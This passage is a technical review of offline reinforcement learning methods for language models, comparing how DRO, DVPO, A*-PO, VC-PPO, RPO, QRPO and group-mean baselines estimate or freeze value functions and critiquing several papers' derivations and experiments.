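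The second assumption also takes for granted that the frozen model is accurate for the current policy, which is the point in dispute. $Q^\pi$ changes during training, and a frozen $Q$ can track it only if $c$ reflects the change. A reward model can score new responses from an improved policy, and a critic can learn the new values from those scores. The two approaches therefore have different information about the policy, even though they start with the same human feedback.

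The paper also argues that rewards are largely policy-invariant. This is true of a finished response, since a correct proof is correct whichever policy wrote it. It is also enough for a method that treats the whole response as one action, because no later choices remain. But the value of a partial proof depends on which policy will finish it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes the same distinction between rewards and values, and reports that even GPT-5 was not an accurate value model without enough information about the policy it was evaluating. The paper's method therefore gives the critic a description of the policy's abilities.

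*$V_0$* (2026) develops the same idea for values at the prompt. Its value model takes information about the current policy as context, so its estimate for a prompt can change with the policy while its weights stay frozen. This is a better defence of freezing than policy invariance, provided the context is kept up to date and the model generalises to policies stronger than those it learned from.

DVPO's pretrained value model is clearly better than PPO's critic at ranking other models' answers. With Llama 3 8B, it gave the better response in UltraFeedback pairs the higher value 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. On new prompts from another dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. But PPO trains its critic to predict the current policy's rewards, which this test doesn't measure, so the results don't settle which model's values are more accurate. The DVPO paper lists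 as a limitation that a fixed critic may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggests refreshing it periodically with new preference data.

### A*-PO estimates the soft value

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, freeze a quantity that is actually constant. Their method, A*-PO, samples $N$ responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and computes

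$$\hat V^*(x)=\beta_1\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta_1}\Big).$$

It then trains the policy on one fresh response per prompt by minimising

$$\Big(\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V^*(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the DRO loss with a frozen value and temperature $\beta_2$. If $\hat V^*$ is exact and both stages use the same temperature, $\pi^*$ minimises the loss whichever distribution supplies the responses. For this single-temperature version, Brantley and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the error from estimating $V^*$ shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$. They assume the reference policy has at least some minimum chance of solving every problem.

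Their experiments use $N=8$ and compute the frozen value $\hat V^*$ with $\beta_1=1/2$, but the policy's loss uses $\beta_2=0.001$, so $\hat V^*$ does not estimate the soft value for that loss. For a problem that the reference policy solves 10% of the time, the soft value is 0.25 at $\beta_1$ but 0.998 at $\beta_2$. An error of this size would move the minimum of the loss away from $\pi^*$ on a fixed log, but it causes little bias on fresh responses, so in practice $\hat V^*$ works mostly as an ordinary baseline.

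The larger $\beta_1$ also has a practical benefit, because it makes the estimate vary much less between samples. On the same problem, all eight reference responses fail with probability 0.43, and the estimate is then 0. If any succeed, the estimate at $\beta_1=0.001$ is at least 0.998. At $\beta_1=1/2$, a single success raises it to only 0.29.

One ablation varied $N$ from 1 to 32 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems. Training reward rose almost steadily with $N$, while accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about $N=8$. Performance also improved as $\beta_1$ fell towards 1/8 from infinity, where the estimate is the reference policy's average reward. This could be because a lower $\beta_1$ gives a baseline closer to the policy's success rate later in training. The quality of a frozen value estimate therefore matters even with fresh data, though probably more because of noise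 than bias.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, A*-PO reached 76.2% on MATH500, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, and took 11 hours while the others each took about 20. At smaller sizes the accuracies were about equal, so the main benefit is speed. A*-PO also ended closest to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.078 at 7B, compared with 0.133 for PPO.

All this requires scoring new responses, which is easy for mathematics with known answers but not when the only feedback is a log of thumbs-up ratings. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) still needs scores, but not up-to-date responses. It applies an A*-PO-style loss to responses from an older copy of the policy and uses this copy as the reference policy. The data therefore come from the reference policy, and $V^*$ stays fixed until the copy is next updated.

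The details of the value estimate matter more without fresh responses. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) studies losses that train on older responses without importance weights, and finds that their target policy is sensitive to how the advantage is normalised. A*-PO's tolerance of mismatched temperatures therefore may not carry over to a fixed log.

### VC-PPO pretrains the critic but keeps updating it

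Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning partly because of how the critic was initialised. Practitioners often start it from a reward model, which has learned to score complete responses and tends to give low scores to early prefixes. The estimated value then rises along a response even when nothing has improved, which inflates the advantages of early tokens. For example, if the value rises by 0.01 at every token and $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage is inflated by about 0.2 early in a long response, but by less than 0.05 five tokens from the end. In the paper's experiments, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

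Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) first trains the critic on responses from a fixed fine-tuned policy, using the actual final rewards as targets. During policy training, the critic keeps learning from new responses, still with final rewards as targets ($\lambda=1$), while the policy's advantages use $\lambda=0.95$ to reduce noise. VC-PPO therefore addresses the critic's bad starting point without relying on the value function staying fixed.

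The ablations used a 32-billion-parameter model. The scores are the percentage of AIME problems solved at the first attempt.

| Method | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO with the same $\lambda$ for policy and critic | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

Pretraining apparently accounts for much of the improvement from 5.6 to 29.4, and responses no longer collapsed in length. But the third row has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run with $\lambda=1$ for both networks, so part of the gain may come from training the critic on final rewards. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run that omits only the pretraining, which would separate the two changes.

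After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1 with 100, but only 25.1 with 150, which Yuan and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. They didn't test a frozen critic, so their results show that good initialisation helps but not whether later updates are necessary.

There is some evidence that updating can keep an estimate accurate. Choi and colleagues compute their baseline from the language model's activations. Every 40 training steps, they compared its predictions with the average reward over eight new responses per prompt. The error and the correlation stayed roughly constant as the policy improved. They didn't include a frozen version of the estimator in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to the updates.

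### One step of improvement in general offline RL

Outside language models, researchers have been training policies against frozen value functions for longer, and on fully fixed data. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the values of the policy that generated the data, then improved the policy once while keeping it close to the data, without re-estimating the values for the new policy. This method beat the published results of iterative actor-critic methods on a large part of D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated control, and was less sensitive to hyperparameters.

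They think this happens because estimating a new policy's value from old data is noisy, and repeatedly optimising against such estimates amplifies the errors. They also suspect that the tasks and data happened to favour a single step. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in other cases the errors from iterating are less serious and taking several steps finds better policies. Snell and colleagues' results with a single-step critic for dialogue fit this pattern.

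The choice between one-step and multi-step methods hardly matters for response-level DRO, because no further decisions follow a complete response. Estimating the prompt's $V^*$ is still difficult. One-step methods are more relevant to token-level critics such as DVPO's, which is trained on logged continuations and then frozen. Freezing it limits how far the policy can safely improve.

### Is value learning the main problem?

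Even a perfect frozen value function doesn't guarantee a good policy, because another algorithm has to turn it into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested how much this second stage matters. They studied only methods that learn values without input from the policy, which ruled out interference between the two. They varied the amount of data for each stage separately in eight simulated robotics and control environments.

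One study found that the method used to extract the policy often mattered more than the method used to learn the value function. It compared AWR, the weighted imitation that Snell and colleagues also tried, with DDPG+BC, which follows the gradient of $Q$ towards better actions while staying near the data. DDPG+BC was about as good as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one simulated running task, with the same value-learning method, DDPG+BC scored 131 and AWR scored 78.

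Park and colleagues also found that policies were often close to optimal in states like those in the training data but did badly in unfamiliar states at test time. Training on data that covered more states helped, even if the behaviour in that data was worse. Better value estimates for familiar states would not have solved this problem.

This is a serious objection to blaming every failure of offline training on the critic, but it doesn't show that joint training is harmless. The study deliberately excluded methods in which a changing policy can damage the value function, and it involved no language models. Still, its comparison between AWR and DDPG+BC suggests a reason for DVPO's good results that is largely unrelated to stability. DRO-V only adjusts the probabilities of logged responses, whereas DVPO samples new responses from the policy and evaluates them with $Q_\phi$. DVPO therefore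 makes more use of the value function, but it also relies on it where it has no data.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) divides the improvement into several stages, each of which keeps the new policy close to the previous one. On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, four stages raised the average score from 41.9 to 79.9 at intermediate total step sizes, but only from 66.6 to 69.1 at small ones. The critic depended on the policy in these runs, because the first stage supplied actions for the critic's training targets. A control that kept the later stages close to the first policy instead of the preceding one did about as well on average, so moving the reference at each stage may not explain the gain.

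They also ran a cleaner test with IQL, the control method on which ILQL is based. IQL's value estimates don't depend on the learned policy. Extra stages helped on one dataset of varied behaviour but caused collapse on two expert datasets where a single stage still worked well. This is consistent with their theoretical guarantee for a fixed critic. If the critic's estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$ for every policy visited during training, the true objective can fall by at most $2\epsilon$ plus the accumulated optimisation error. Unlike DVPO's lemma, this bound depends on the critic's accuracy for the policies that training reaches, but a fixed dataset gives no direct way to check that accuracy.

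## Replacing the learned value with an estimate from the data

Most ways of getting a good frozen value need new responses, which offline training doesn't have. An alternative is to drop the value network and compute each prompt's constant from the scores already in the log. Faye and colleagues proposed this in June 2025 as Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO) and have since revised the paper. They also make the most direct case against DRO.

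### The objections to DRO

Faye and colleagues are right that the two networks are coupled, as the mixed derivative of the DRO loss showed. They also object that the value network has to learn from off-policy data, which causes high variance, and that the policy learns only relative to a reference model and never directly from the reward.

The objection about variance is weaker because DRO-V uses no importance weights, which are the usual source of high variance in off-policy training. The objection about the reference model applies equally to RPO, whose loss also fits the log-ratio to the reward minus a value.

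The 2025 version claims that joint training often becomes unstable when the data differ from the policy, but it gives no measurement or citation. A table in that version rates DRO as "sensitive" to estimation errors and RPO as "less sensitive", also without numbers, while the abstract attributes DRO's strong results to "its simplicity and stability".

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) similarly write in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that DRO loses the simplicity and stability of related methods because it learns a policy and a value function together. They left DRO out of their experiments for this reason and because it has no open implementation, so of the two groups, only Faye and colleagues ran it.

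### What RPO's formula computes

For a prompt with logged responses $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and scores $r_1,\dots,r_m$, RPO estimates the partition function and the soft value as

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)\,e^{r_j/\tau},\qquad \hat V(x)=\tau\log\hat Z(x),$$

and then trains the policy alone by minimising

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\frac{r_i-\hat V(x_i)}{\tau}\Big)^2.$$

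Apart from a factor of $1/\tau^2$, this is the DRO loss with the value frozen at $\hat V$.

The sum in $\hat Z$ covers only the logged responses, so it is accurate only if the reference policy assigns them nearly all of its probability, and for language it assigns them almost none. Suppose a prompt has four logged responses, each with a log-probability of −100 under the reference policy, and $\tau=1$. The table compares the formula as written with one that averages $e^{r/\tau}$ over the four responses.

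| Reward | Target log-ratio, as written | Target probability, as written | Target log-ratio with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 0 (two responses) | 98.4 | 0.20 each | −0.24 |
| −1 | 97.4 | 0.07 | −1.24 |

The target probabilities in the third column sum to one, so a policy that matched them could never generate a response outside the dataset. $\hat V$ is about −98, far below the lowest reward, so the policy imitates all the data. In the first update, the worst response gets 98% of the weight of the best one, so training is initially almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on all four responses.

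When responses differ in length, the formula can even give more probability to the worse one. Suppose a short response has log-probability −50 and reward −1, and a long one has log-probability −100 and reward 1. The target then gives the long, better response a probability of only about $e^{-48}$.

With one response per prompt, $\hat V$ equals $r+\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, so the reward cancels and the loss for each record reduces to $\tfrac12(\log\pi_\theta(y|x))^2$. A thumbs-down response then gets a target probability of 1, just like a thumbs-up one. The averaged version also fails, because it sets $\hat V=r$ and the target log-ratio to zero, so the policy learns nothing. Faye and colleagues introduce RPO as a method for single-trajectory data, but they acknowledge in the revised paper that it needs several responses to each prompt.

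Averaging over the logged responses estimates $Z$ only if they came from the reference policy. For the hard prompt from earlier, 10% of the reference policy's responses earn a thumbs-up and $V^*=0.159$. If the logged responses came from a better model and half of them earned a thumbs-up, the estimated value would be 0.62. The loss would then have its minimum at a thumbs-up probability of 0.16 instead of the optimal 0.23, so the policy would be worse even though the responses were better. Weighting each response by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ would correct the average, but $\mu$ is unknown for most logs.

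The revised paper still has the sum, but it no longer has the first version's link to a code repository. Some reported results suggest that the experiments may not have followed the formula literally. A policy that matched the targets in the table would have a KL divergence of about 99 from the reference policy, yet Faye and colleagues describe RPO's optimisation as stable.

They also added random noise to the rewards. As its standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 1, RPO's win rates against SFT, as judged by GPT-4o, fell by 6 to 7 points on each of six models. Noise of this size should barely affect early updates whose targets are all close to 100. Neither result is conclusive, because a short run could stop far from its target and noise could matter more later in training.

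### RPO's experiments as evidence about DRO

The first version compared RPO with three baselines on UltraFeedback, using Flan-T5 models of 77 million, 783 million and 2.85 billion parameters. Each of the 1,000 evaluation examples included a response with the top score of 10. Each cell shows how often RPO's response won, first with Mistral as the judge and then with LLaMA.

| | Small | Large | XL |
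|---|---|---|---|
| RPO against SFT | 82.8% / 63.7% | 84.2% / 73.0% | 83.0% / 68.4% |
| RPO against KTO | 82.6% / 65.8% | 86.5% / 72.3% | 93.6% / 61.2% |
| RPO against DRO | 84.0% / 65.3% | 84.9% / 74.8% | 83.2% / 67.2% |

RPO beat DRO by nearly the same margin as it beat SFT, which implies DRO training achieved very little. But in Richemond and colleagues' experiments, DRO-V won 78.9% of comparisons with the SFT model at nearly the same model size. The two teams used the same dataset, learning rate and temperature, but different optimisers and judges.

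This result could mean that DRO is fragile, since a modest change of set-up apparently removed its benefit, but it could also come from a mistake in the reimplementation. A a third possibility is that the judge favours whichever response comes first and RPO's responses always came first. The 2025 paper doesn't mention swapping the order. It also doesn't compare DRO directly with SFT, which would have helped to narrow down the explanations.

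RPO also did better than DRO on automatic metrics such as BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure similarity to a reference text. This is weak evidence about preferences, because a method that mostly imitates its dataset would do well on these metrics.

Removing the value network did not make all results stable. At $\tau=0.1$, the large RPO model won 59.5% of Mistral's comparisons with SFT, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points, while the XL model won 90.2%. Faye and colleagues attribute the drop to instability from overly sharp weighting of preferences.

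The revised version adds Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to the three T5 models and uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as judges. It also plots the KL divergence from the reference policy during training, which grows for DRO on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is the closest evidence to a direct observation of instability in DRO, but growth alone doesn't establish instability because any policy that learns must diverge from the reference. If the reference policy's rewards on a prompt were normally distributed with variance 1, the optimal policy at $\tau=1$ would have a KL divergence of 0.5. A run whose divergence kept rising well past that level would be moving away from the optimum.

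Even then, the curve would not show that the value network was the cause. The policy can also drift because responses are missing from the data or the learning rate is too high. Faye and colleagues used one learning rate and $\tau=1$ for every method, so DRO may have run with poor settings on the larger models. They don't report the value error, which would show whether the learned values became inaccurate before the policy got worse.

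The revised paper also does not vary the gap between the data and the policy, although its claim is about that gap. In it, "out-of-distribution" refers to new benchmarks, which change the prompts after training but not the relationship between $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ during training.

Faye and colleagues also leave unclear how much their results vary between runs. The first version of the paper gives standard deviations without saying what varied, and the revised version reports neither error bars nor multiple seeds. This makes it hard to interpret their test with fewer responses per prompt. They conclude that RPO benefits from having enough responses, but for all six models the win rate against SFT was higher with 75% of the responses than with all of them. Removing responses may have helped, or the variation between runs may be larger than the effect the test was meant to detect.

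### DRO-P uses one variance for the whole batch

Richemond and colleagues had already tried a version of DRO without a value network. If the value always fits the current policy perfectly, the DRO loss becomes half the variance of $r-\tau\ell_\theta$ among responses to the same prompt. A single response has no variance, so their policy-only algorithm, DRO-P, uses the variance across a batch in which every record has a different prompt. This keeps the method applicable to single-trajectory data, but it changes the loss. By the usual decomposition of variance, the batch variance is on average

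$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\big(r-\tau\ell_\theta\,\big|\,x\big)\Big]+\mathrm{Var}_x\big(V^{\pi_\theta}(x)\big),$$

where $V^{\pi_\theta}(x)$ is the best-fitting value for the current policy. The first term is the one DRO needs. The second penalises differences in value between prompts, although real differences in difficulty make the correct values differ. To reduce it, the policy has to move away from the data on hard prompts and imitate the data on easy ones.

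If the easy and hard prompts from earlier are equally common and the reference policy wrote the data, DRO-P's optimum gives thumbs-up probabilities of 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.46 on the hard one, against the correct 0.96 and 0.23. Training raises the average thumbs-up rate from 0.50 to 0.71, so a judge would prefer the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's. But it lowers the KL-regularised objective, which the policy is meant to maximise, from 0.50 to 0.48.

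Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-P does not collapse and can beat the SFT model but is less competitive than DRO-V, though they give no win rates for DRO-P. DRO-P has no value parameters that could interfere with the policy, so its weaker results suggest that using one constant for all prompts hurts performance more than joint training does, at least on this dataset. The ablation of DRO-V with a single value per batch also suggests this. The printed update for DRO-P also gives the variance of the log-ratios twice the weight that the loss implies, which would make the policy more conservative and might explain part of the gap.

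### Two responses recover the correct variance

With two scored responses to the same prompt, one can estimate the variance within that prompt directly. For two independent draws of any quantity, the average squared difference is twice the variance. Half the variance of $r-\tau\ell_\theta$ is therefore

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\tau\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_1)-\ell_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big].$$

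Richemond and colleagues give this form in an appendix, with samples from the policy and a factor of $\tfrac12$. For a fixed log, the samples come from $\mu$ and the factor is $\tfrac14$, but scaling the loss doesn't change which policy minimizes it. Replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives the IPO loss, so the pairwise methods and DRO-V differ mainly in how they handle the per-prompt constant.

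The identity holds for any data distribution, which gives it a large advantage over RPO's average. RPO estimates the value from rewards alone, which requires data from the reference policy. The pairwise loss compares both rewards and log-ratios, and at the optimum $r-\tau\ell$ equals $V^*$ for every response, regardless of its source. The loss uses neither a value network, which could lag behind the policy, nor an estimate of $Z$, which could be wrong.

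This estimate requires a second scored response for every prompt, which logs of user ratings rarely contain. Each response's baseline comes from only one other response, so the updates are noisy. Averaging the baseline over more responses per prompt, as Cao and colleagues do, reduces the noise.

The pairwise loss doesn't solve the problem of missing responses. In the earlier example where the log never contains response C, the loss is zero whenever A is $e$ times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. If training starts from the reference policy with one logit per response, C ends with probability 0.18. With a learned value, C ended with probability 0.16 or 0.34, depending on the value network's starting point. The pairwise loss removes the dependence on the value network, but C's final probability still doesn't reflect its reward.

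Matrenok and colleagues make a related criticism of pairwise methods. Training can increase the difference between two responses while lowering the probability of both, and the lost probability may go to responses outside the data. They argue that a fixed target for each response prevents this, but setting that target requires knowing the constant.

### Quantile rewards make the partition function known

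Matrenok and colleagues obtain the constant by changing the reward. They first note that $Z(x)$ depends on the reference policy only through the distribution of its rewards. $Z$ can be estimated from sampled rewards, but at low temperatures rare high rewards dominate the average. For rewards with a standard normal distribution and $\tau=0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. At $\tau=1$, 100 samples would be enough to estimate $Z$ to within about 13%.

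Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

$$r_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

A response that scores higher than 80% of the reference policy's responses gets a quantile reward of 0.8. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Hence

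$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\tau}\,dt=\tau\big(e^{1/\tau}-1\big).$$

For small $\tau$, the soft value $\tau\log Z$ is very close to $1+\tau\log\tau$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_q(x,y)-1-\tau\log\tau-\tau\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the DRO loss with a known constant in place of the learned value. The same constant is correct for every prompt because the quantile transformation removes differences in difficulty. At $\tau=0.1$ the constant is 0.77, so training raises a logged response's probability only if the response beats 77% of the reference policy's responses. The best response becomes about ten times as likely, and a median one about one fifteenth as likely.

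The transformation changes the objective as well as the constant. If the reference policy's answers to a prompt are all nearly equal in quality, QRPO still spreads their quantile rewards from 0 to 1, so small differences in quality become large differences in reward. Matrenok and colleagues show that the new optimum approximates Best-of-$N$ sampling with $N=1/\tau+1$, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. At $\tau=0.1$, $N$ is 11.

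QRPO also needs a reward function that can score new responses. Before training, it generates responses to every prompt from the reference policy and scores them. The quantile reward of a logged response is the share of these reference responses that score no higher than it does. The experiments used 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt. Training itself needs no further responses.

A log of user ratings would not be enough, because nobody has rated the newly generated responses. The formula for $Z$ also doesn't hold for binary ratings, because their quantiles aren't uniform. At $\tau=1$, the exact constants for the quantile rewards are 0.94 for the easy prompt and 0.91 for the hard one, while the uniform formula gives 0.54 for both. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values, but it again requires estimating $Z$ for each prompt.

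With one reference response per prompt, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so at $\tau=0.1$ the target log-ratio is either −7.7 or 2.3. The estimated quantile is still correct on average, so with a squared loss this noise doesn't change which policy minimizes the expected loss. A noisy estimate of $Z$ is more harmful because taking its logarithm introduces a bias.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL. They trained 225 models per method, selected settings on a validation set and used three seeds. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference policy. REBEL fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards, so it uses the same pairwise regression as the identity above. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. Magpie-Air is a dataset of responses from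 a model stronger than the starting models.

| | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO has or ties for the highest score in every column, and the searches were equally large for all methods. Its lead over REBEL is the most relevant result here, because QRPO uses a known constant, while in REBEL the constant cancels. However, QRPO also optimises a different reward, so the constant may not explain the whole difference. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

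Unlike the RPO experiments, these experiments also varied the source of the training responses. With $\tau=0.1$ and enough reference responses, QRPO did better on responses from its own reference model than on those from the stronger model. With $\tau=0.003$, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall. The source of the data therefore mattered even without a learned value function. The two sources differ in response quality as well as distribution shift, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shift.

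For UltraFeedback, most methods did best after newly scored responses from the initial model replaced the dataset's own. QRPO's score in the UltraFeedback columns may therefore not come from training on a fixed log.

### Group means on off-policy data

The simplest estimate from the data is GRPO's baseline, the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The usual justification assumes the responses were sampled from the current policy, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives GRPO's update without assuming anything about where the responses came from.

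The derivation starts from the pairwise squared loss, with the current policy as the reference. Before the first step, every log-ratio is therefore zero, and the difference between two responses is just $r_i-r_j$. The gradient for one pair is proportional to

$$-(r_i-r_j)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j|x)\big).$$

Adding this up over all pairs in a group of $K$ responses collects, for each response, its reward minus every other reward. The total is proportional to

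$$-\sum_{i=1}^K(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. One descent step is therefore exactly a REINFORCE step with the group mean as the baseline.

The argument covers only one step, because the next step uses the updated policy as its reference. DRO keeps its reference fixed, so the log-ratios are no longer zero once training begins, and the correct baseline becomes the group's mean of $r-\tau\ell_\theta$. Keeping the plain mean reward in the DRO loss biases the result again. For the hard prompt, when half of the logged responses have a thumbs-up, using the mean reward of 0.5 as the value gives a thumbs-up probability of 0.18 instead of 0.23.

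Without a fixed reference, repeated steps can converge to the wrong response. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* shows this with a three-action example. With one logit per action and a large logged dataset, each step changes an action's logit in proportion to $\mu(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, which doesn't depend on the current policy. The logits therefore keep moving in the same direction, and the policy converges to the action for which this product is largest.

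The policy may not converge to the response with the highest reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and make up 5%, 60% and 35% of the log. The mean reward is 0.53, and multiplying each response's share of the log by its reward minus the mean gives 0.024, 0.162 and −0.186. The policy converges to the second response, which has the largest product because it is much more common in the log than the best one.

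The paper recommends limiting the size of policy updates and choosing the training data deliberately, such as by dropping some low-reward responses. In this example, removing all responses with reward 0 raises the mean to 0.815. The second response is now below average, so only the best response is reinforced, and the policy converges to it. For GRPO, the paper attributes more of the stability to clipping than to importance weights. Clipping can stop a policy from moving too far on a badly balanced log, but it doesn't change which responses have rewards above the baseline.
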